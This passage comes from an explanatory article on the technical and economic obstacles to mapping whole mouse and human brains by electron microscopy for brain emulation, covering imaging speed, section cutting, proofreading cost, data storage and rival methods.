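They found this about as good for tracing as a uniform scan at 1,000 nanoseconds, which takes more than six times as long. Across worm, mouse and human tissue, scanning was about five to seven times faster. They scanned a small volume of mouse cortex even faster, at an average of 99 nanoseconds. In that volume, software reconstructed 65% of the spines on three dendrites without a split, close to the 67% for H01. The volume was only 3 µm deep, too shallow to measure how often software would wrongly merge two cells over a long distance.

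This helps laboratories that own an ordinary SEM, and one of the developers told Harvard Gazette (2026) that such a microscope could eventually match "a very expensive and rare machine". It helps much less with whole brains, because one microscope imaging a mouse brain with voxels of 4 × 4 × 30 nm at 155 nanoseconds per pixel would need about 5,100 years of beam time. Current multibeam SEMs cannot directly use the method, because their beams move together and cannot each return to a different spot.

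ZoomSEM takes coarse images and sharpens them with a neural network. Shou, Xiong and colleagues (*ZoomSEM*, 2026) imaged the same mouse tissue with pixels of 4, 16, 32 and 64 nm and trained the network to predict the 4 nm image from each of the coarser ones. The network also uses the neighbouring sections, since a membrane that is unclear in one section may be clearer in the next. A 64 nm pixel covers the area of 256 pixels of 4 nm, so in theory the scan is 256 times faster. In practice the speedup was 29.2 times, because stage movements and data handling take as long as before and the network needs time to run. The speedup was 21 times with 32 nm pixels and 10 times with 16 nm pixels.

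The sharpened image contains detail that the microscope did not record. An axon 50 nm wide is about three pixels across with 16 nm pixels, one and a half with 32 nm pixels and less than one with 64 nm pixels. When two such axons run side by side, the coarse image may hardly show the membrane between them, so the network has to infer the membrane's position from the surroundings and the tissue it was trained on. A misplaced membrane can look as sharp as a correctly placed one. Shou and colleagues found that a rival method produced images in a convincing style but with many incorrect structures. Meirovitch and colleagues note more generally that processing an image cannot reliably supply information that the microscope did not acquire.

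Shou and colleagues mostly tested the network by comparing its images with real 4 nm scans, pixel by pixel and by checking whether software drew the same outlines in both. ZoomSEM did better than the other methods at every scale. Synaptic vesicles were visible in images sharpened from 16 and 32 nm but not from 64 nm, where the synaptic cleft was still visible. The spine necks they examined were preserved at all three scales. At 32 nm, they also traced by hand one axon terminal and the spine it contacts, with short stretches of the axon and dendrite on either side.

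None of this measures how often a long, thin axon would be attached to the wrong cell, which is the error that matters most for a connectome. Until someone traces many axons through both a sharpened volume and a real one, the 32 and 64 nm settings are hard to trust for a whole brain. The tenfold gain at 16 nm looks safer because, as Zheng and colleagues note, earlier work found that software can trace neurons well in images reduced to 8 or 16 nm per pixel. But those images began as finer scans, and averaging their pixels removed some of the noise.

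### The cutting bottleneck

For a long time microscopes could not keep up with the cutting machines. *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* (Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) reports that an ATUM could cut enough sections in a day to fill a petabyte with images, while a microscope recorded about a terabyte, a thousandth as much. The cutting machines would not keep up with two hundred beam-deflection TEMs, which would need about 1.35 mm³ of new sections every day to finish a mouse brain in 370 days.

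Thicker sections would require fewer cuts, and they are sturdier and easier to collect. An ion beam can then thin each section inside the microscope, as in FIBSEM. In ordinary FIBSEM, the beam runs along the surface, which limits the width of the block. A gas-cluster ion beam comes from above at lower energy, so it can mill a surface of any width evenly.

Collins and colleagues also describe combining a broad ion beam with a multibeam microscope that detects electrons passing through the section. The sections would be 100 to 10,000 nm thick. At 1,000 nm, a mouse brain would make 500,000 sections of one square millimetre, compared with 12.5 million at 40 nm. They call the method promising but give no speed for it in their comparison. But milling destroys each layer, as FIBSEM does, and layers of 10 nm instead of 40 nm would require four times as many images.

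*How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* describes ATUM-FIB, a more selective version that already exists for small regions. A laboratory cuts sections 2–10 µm thick, looks through them with a light microscope and an SEM, and mills only the places of interest. Whole brain emulation would require milling all of the tissue.

With ordinary thin sections, one GridTape machine can collect more than 4,000 a day, each about one square millimetre in area and 40 nm thick. Collins and colleagues calculate that at this rate, 0.16 mm³ per day, one machine would need 8.56 years for a mouse brain. ATLUM's speed in 2008 was equivalent to about 0.11 mm³ per day, so cutting has become only about one and a half times faster. Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed a tenfold increase when they estimated that 1,000 machines could cut a human brain in 3.5 years. At GridTape's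 speed, 1,000 machines would take about 20 years.

Nine GridTape machines could supply the 200 microscopes, so the number of machines is a smaller problem than their reliability. A microscope can retake a bad picture, but a section that tears or falls off the tape is lost. If one section in a thousand were lost, a mouse brain would be missing 12,500. Wider knives would reduce the number of sections, and an ATUM with a 4 mm blade has reliably cut sections 3 mm on each side. But a standard TEM grid holds at most 1 × 2 mm, so sections that wide would have to go to an SEM, which has so far been slower than a TEM for the same money.

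## From pilot volumes to a whole mouse or human brain

The main US effort to scale up these methods is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023. NIH announced 11 grants, projected to total $150 million over five years. Five fund electron-microscope methods for mapping the mouse brain. The others fund tracing neurons with DNA barcodes and imaging the brains of humans and other primates.

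### The pilot projects

A centre led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard aims to image 10 mm³ of mouse brain in and around the hippocampus, the same volume as the roadmap's example from the visual cortex. The imaging will produce tens of petabytes of data. The project runs from September 2023 to August 2028, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record. Google is helping with the tracing, and its *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* puts the hippocampus at 2–3% of the mouse brain.

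The Allen Institute leads another centre, which is building a pipeline for the whole mouse brain. Most of its published work is on the mouse visual cortex, but the institute also plans to reconstruct movement circuits in mice and monkeys. As of late 2026, neither centre seems to have announced a finished scan of 10 mm³. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the programme aims to reach 17 mm³, about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole mouse brain by 2033.

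The director of the BRAIN Initiative, the NIH programme behind the whole-mouse effort, expects the work to take many years (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*). It is unclear whether the money will last that long. The New York Times (2025) reported that the effort had an uncertain future after a 40% cut in the initiative's funding.

BRAIN CONNECTS has also funded at least one project outside the original 11. University of Illinois Chicago's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* describes a $4.8 million grant to test photoemission microscopy, in which an ultraviolet laser knocks electrons out of the section, and a brighter laser allows faster imaging. The team hopes to image a mouse brain in three years, but so far it has published only early pictures of brain tissue. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at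 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a programme that would start with smaller vertebrates and work up to the mouse.

### What a whole mouse brain would cost

The best-known cost estimate comes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity. Schons gives its figures as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, which means finding and correcting the tracing software's mistakes. An adaptation by E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, adds $800 million for aligning the images and dividing them into cells, bringing the total to about $8–22 billion.

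The imaging figure assumes that 20 electron microscopes run continuously for five years:

**500 mm³ ÷ (20 microscopes × 60 months) ≈ 0.42 mm³ per microscope per month**

That is twice the projected speed of beam-deflection TEM at 65% uptime and more than four times the measured speed of the microscope that imaged H01. But even if Wellcome's microscopes turned out to be half as fast, a laboratory could buy twice as many. Forty-two beam-deflection TEMs would cost about $21 million, which is small compared with the cost of proofreading.

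Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain with the technology of the time might take 100,000 person-years. The $7–21 billion then works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year, which seems reasonable for trained staff and their overheads. Wellcome recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10–15 years. It expects only a handful of centres to do the imaging, while many more could share the later work.

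Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, although another estimate in the same essay is in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures assume that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

### When the images are good enough to trace

Proofreaders can correct software mistakes, but they cannot recover tissue missing from the images. They can usually match axons across one lost section, but perhaps not across several in a row, so the longest gap matters more than the total number of lost sections. If a cutting machine lost one section in a thousand at random, a mouse brain cut into 12.5 million sections would have about 12 places where two neighbouring sections were missing, and probably none where three were. But in practice, a damaged knife or a fault in the tape can spoil many sections in a row.

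Poor alignment causes a different error. If software places one section 100 nm too far to the left, a thin axon's outline may overlap its neighbour's in the next section, and the tracing software may join the two. This merge error gives one cell another cell's synapses, and several merges in a row can join many cells into one. A split error breaks a neuron into pieces, so some of its synapses end up on a fragment not linked to any known cell.

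Small error rates add up along an axon. Suppose that software traces each millimetre correctly 99% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The branches of one mouse axon can have a combined length of more than 100 mm. The chance of tracing 100 mm without a mistake is:

**0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%**

The chance of tracing a metre of axon without an error is then about 0.004%, so software that looks excellent in a small test volume can still get most long axons wrong.

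*Autoproof* (2025) describes correcting every error in datasets of this size as intractable, so laboratories aim for a chosen level of completeness instead. Proofreaders first separate cells that the software has wrongly merged. They then decide whether to join pairs of fragments for which the software's result was uncertain. Finally, they try to attach the remaining loose pieces.

For the male fly, Berg and colleagues proofread every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections. In the finished map, 94% of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron but only 42% of the receiving sites do, because many fine twigs have not been attached to their neurons. The connectome is complete in that it has essentially all the traceable neurons, but it does not yet have all their connections.

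### How much proofreading a mouse needs

Proofreading the male fly connectome took an estimated 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 88,000 hours for 166,691 neurons, or about 32 minutes per neuron. At the same rate, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would take about 18,500 person-years.

Mouse neurons are much larger than fly neurons and have more branches, so the software can go wrong in more places. Schons gives the time to correct one mouse neuron as 40 hours or more. Multiplying 40 hours by the mouse brain's 70 million neurons probably gives too high a total, because many of them are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which should take far less time.

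*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron on H01, the sample of human cortex. Complete neurons would take longer, because the sample was so thin that most of the neurons had lost many of their branches.

The table applies these rates to a mouse brain. The last row uses the speed that Schons reports for PATHFINDER, a newer tracing system.

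| Basis of the estimate | Hours per neuron | Person-years for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly | 0.5 | 18,500 |
| H01, human cortex | 3.5 | 120,000 |
| Large mouse neurons | 40 | 1.4 million |
| Wellcome | 2.9 | 100,000 |
| PATHFINDER | 0.1 | 3,700 |

### Automatic correction

RoboEM, a program that steers along an axon through the images, was an early sign that software could do much of this work. Collins and colleagues report that it cost 400 times less than human annotation of about the same accuracy. It also resolved split errors 3.5 times better than flood-filling networks, the type of software that traced the male fly.

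*Autoproof* tested automated joining of fragments on the male fly. Its software could make 90% of the useful joins with 20% of the human effort, and it joined 200,000 fragments without a person checking each one.

The biggest reported gain is for mouse tissue. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes several ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then assesses whether the resulting shape is plausible. It was trained on thousands of examples of neurons that people had checked. On axons in a volume of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software and made proofreading up to 84 times faster.

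Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 µm³ of tissue per hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of 500 mm³ would need 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. At Wellcome's implied cost per person-year, that would cost $260–780 million. But if 67,200 µm³ per hour is an 84-fold improvement, the old speed was 800 µm³ per hour, which implies about 310,000 person-years for a mouse brain. Compared with Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, the gain is closer to 27-fold. That is still very large, but it is extrapolated from one small volume, where no axon can be followed for its full length and few rare errors can accumulate.

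Proofreading was still the slowest step in June 2026, according to *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained a single neural network on them to correct both splits and merges. An earlier test, *ConnectomeBench* (2025), found that general-purpose language models were worse than experts at proofreading. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result may be out of date.

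### Storing the images

At one byte per voxel, images of a whole mouse brain with 18 nm cubic voxels would take up 86 petabytes. Collins and colleagues price the hard disks at about $940,000. With the finer voxels of the MICrONS scan, 4 × 4 × 40 nm, the images would take up 780 petabytes and the disks would cost about $8.6 million. Wellcome's figure of 500 petabytes corresponds to 10 nm cubic voxels. These prices cover a single copy and leave out servers, electricity and the computing needed to align and trace the images.

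Collins and colleagues cite a compression method that made electron-microscope images up to 128 times smaller without making automatic tracing significantly worse. At that ratio, 780 petabytes would shrink to about six. An emulation project might want to keep more data, because images that are good enough for following membranes may have lost details of the synapses.

### The human brain

A human brain is 2,400 times larger than a mouse brain. At the projected speed of beam-deflection TEM with 65% uptime, imaging a human brain in ten years would take 48,000 microscopes costing $24 billion. With 18 nm cubic voxels, the images would take up 206 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), and the disks to store them would cost $2.3 billion. With 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxels, they would take up about 1,900 exabytes, and the disks would cost $21 billion.

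Proofreading a human connectome at the H01 rate would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. At PATHFINDER's speed it would still take about nine million person-years, so the work depends on software that needs almost no human help. The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the amount of data, and is instead mapping the larger axons with light microscopes. Collins and colleagues think electron microscopy at that scale is very unlikely for a long time, and recommend exploring X-ray imaging before anyone makes a massive investment.

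### What the images leave out

Even a perfect wiring diagram might not be enough for an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that a silent synapse, which does not pass on signals, looks like an active one. They also thought that receptors and transmitters might need separate labelling.

Software can now infer some of this from the images. The male fly connectome includes predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. But the software also has to find the synapses, and Berg and colleagues report a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so about 18% of the synaptic sites it detected were false and it missed about 19% of the real ones.

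A connection's strength is harder to read from an image. Modellers can count the synapses between two cells, and larger synapses tend to be stronger, but they can't tell from either measure whether a particular synapse is silent. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy records very little about receptor types or ion channels, which help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. They call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

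A model of the fly brain suggests that wiring alone can reproduce some brain function. Schons describes how a group at UC Berkeley simulated all 140,000 neurons in 2024, using a real fly's wiring diagram, the strengths of the connections and whether each was excitatory or inhibitory. When the group sent a sugar signal into the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model reproduced feeding and grooming. This is encouraging for short neural circuits with a clear input and output, but the group had silenced most of the simulated brain, and the model did not reproduce learning, flight or courtship.

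Recording the brain's activity before the scan would help fill the gaps, as MICrONS did for part of the visual cortex. This is not yet possible for a whole mouse brain, because the largest recordings cover about one million of its 70 million neurons. Schons therefore expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals. These would be generic models of a species' brain, so they would not be whole brain emulations in the sense of copies of one particular brain.

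### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

The main rival to electron microscopy is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and which can label molecules at the same time. In *A new light on neural connections*, Januszewski and Jain (2025) write that the version they helped to develop "works as well as electron microscopy-based connectomics". preLights, a site where biologists review new preprints, adds that this version can detect electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells. But the largest sample was tiny and took 6.5 hours, a rate of over nine months per cubic millimetre. Collins and colleagues, one of whom works at E11 Bio, calculate that $100 million of faster light microscopes could image an expanded mouse brain in about five days. Their calculation combines a microscope and a degree of expansion that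 nobody had used together at the necessary resolution, and they acknowledge that there is no proper method for cutting up a brain before or after expansion. E11 Bio also wants to make proofreading easier by giving each neuron a barcode, its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours. It has tried these barcodes in part of a mouse hippocampus. If they work throughout a brain, software could match two distant pieces of an axon by their colours, without tracing every nanometre between them.

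### One whole brain or many samples

Some neuroscientists would rather spend the money on many smaller samples. Moritz Helmstaedter's review *Synaptic-resolution connectomics* (2026) lists both "connectomic screening" and mapping large brains as goals for the field. Screening means mapping enough samples to make comparisons, for example between healthy and diseased animals. A single mouse brain cannot show which features of its wiring are typical of mice.

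Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images used in FlyWire, is building a facility for such comparisons at the University of Vermont with $19 million from the US National Science Foundation. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that the facility will take on smaller projects for researchers without access to the technology, and that Bock does not want to spend the next part of his career on another "Mount Everest". Still, the University of Vermont's *Bock Comments on 3D Mouse Brain Map in New York Times Article* quotes him as saying of a whole mouse brain, "It's totally doable, and I think it's worth doing."

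Bock and Helmstaedter both co-wrote *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), which argues for mapping a whole mouse connectome, so the disagreement is mostly about what to fund first. The paper argues that it is now hard to imagine a study of the best-mapped parts of the fly brain that ignores the wiring diagram.

The reason to scan a whole brain is that its circuits extend across it. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains many axons that come from elsewhere, and the cells they belong to can't be identified from the sample. Earlier fly maps covered either the brain or the nerve cord, so researchers had to match cells from different animals to study the connections between the two. Berg and colleagues scanned both together in a male fly, which let them trace pathways all the way from the senses to the muscles.

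The same connectome also supports the case for comparing brains. Berg and colleagues compared it with maps of female brains and found 262 types of neuron that only males have and 69 that only females have. Wellcome wants both kinds of work, and thinks many smaller mouse samples, with records of activity or molecular labels, are needed to get the most from one complete brain.

Emulation will eventually need whole brains, but the first ones can come from animals with smaller brains than mice. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies. They also recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals to find out which details an emulation needs. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have begun this with a larval zebrafish. They recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it behaved, then scanned its brain with an electron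 microscope. Schons puts the project's cost at more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was the most laborious part.
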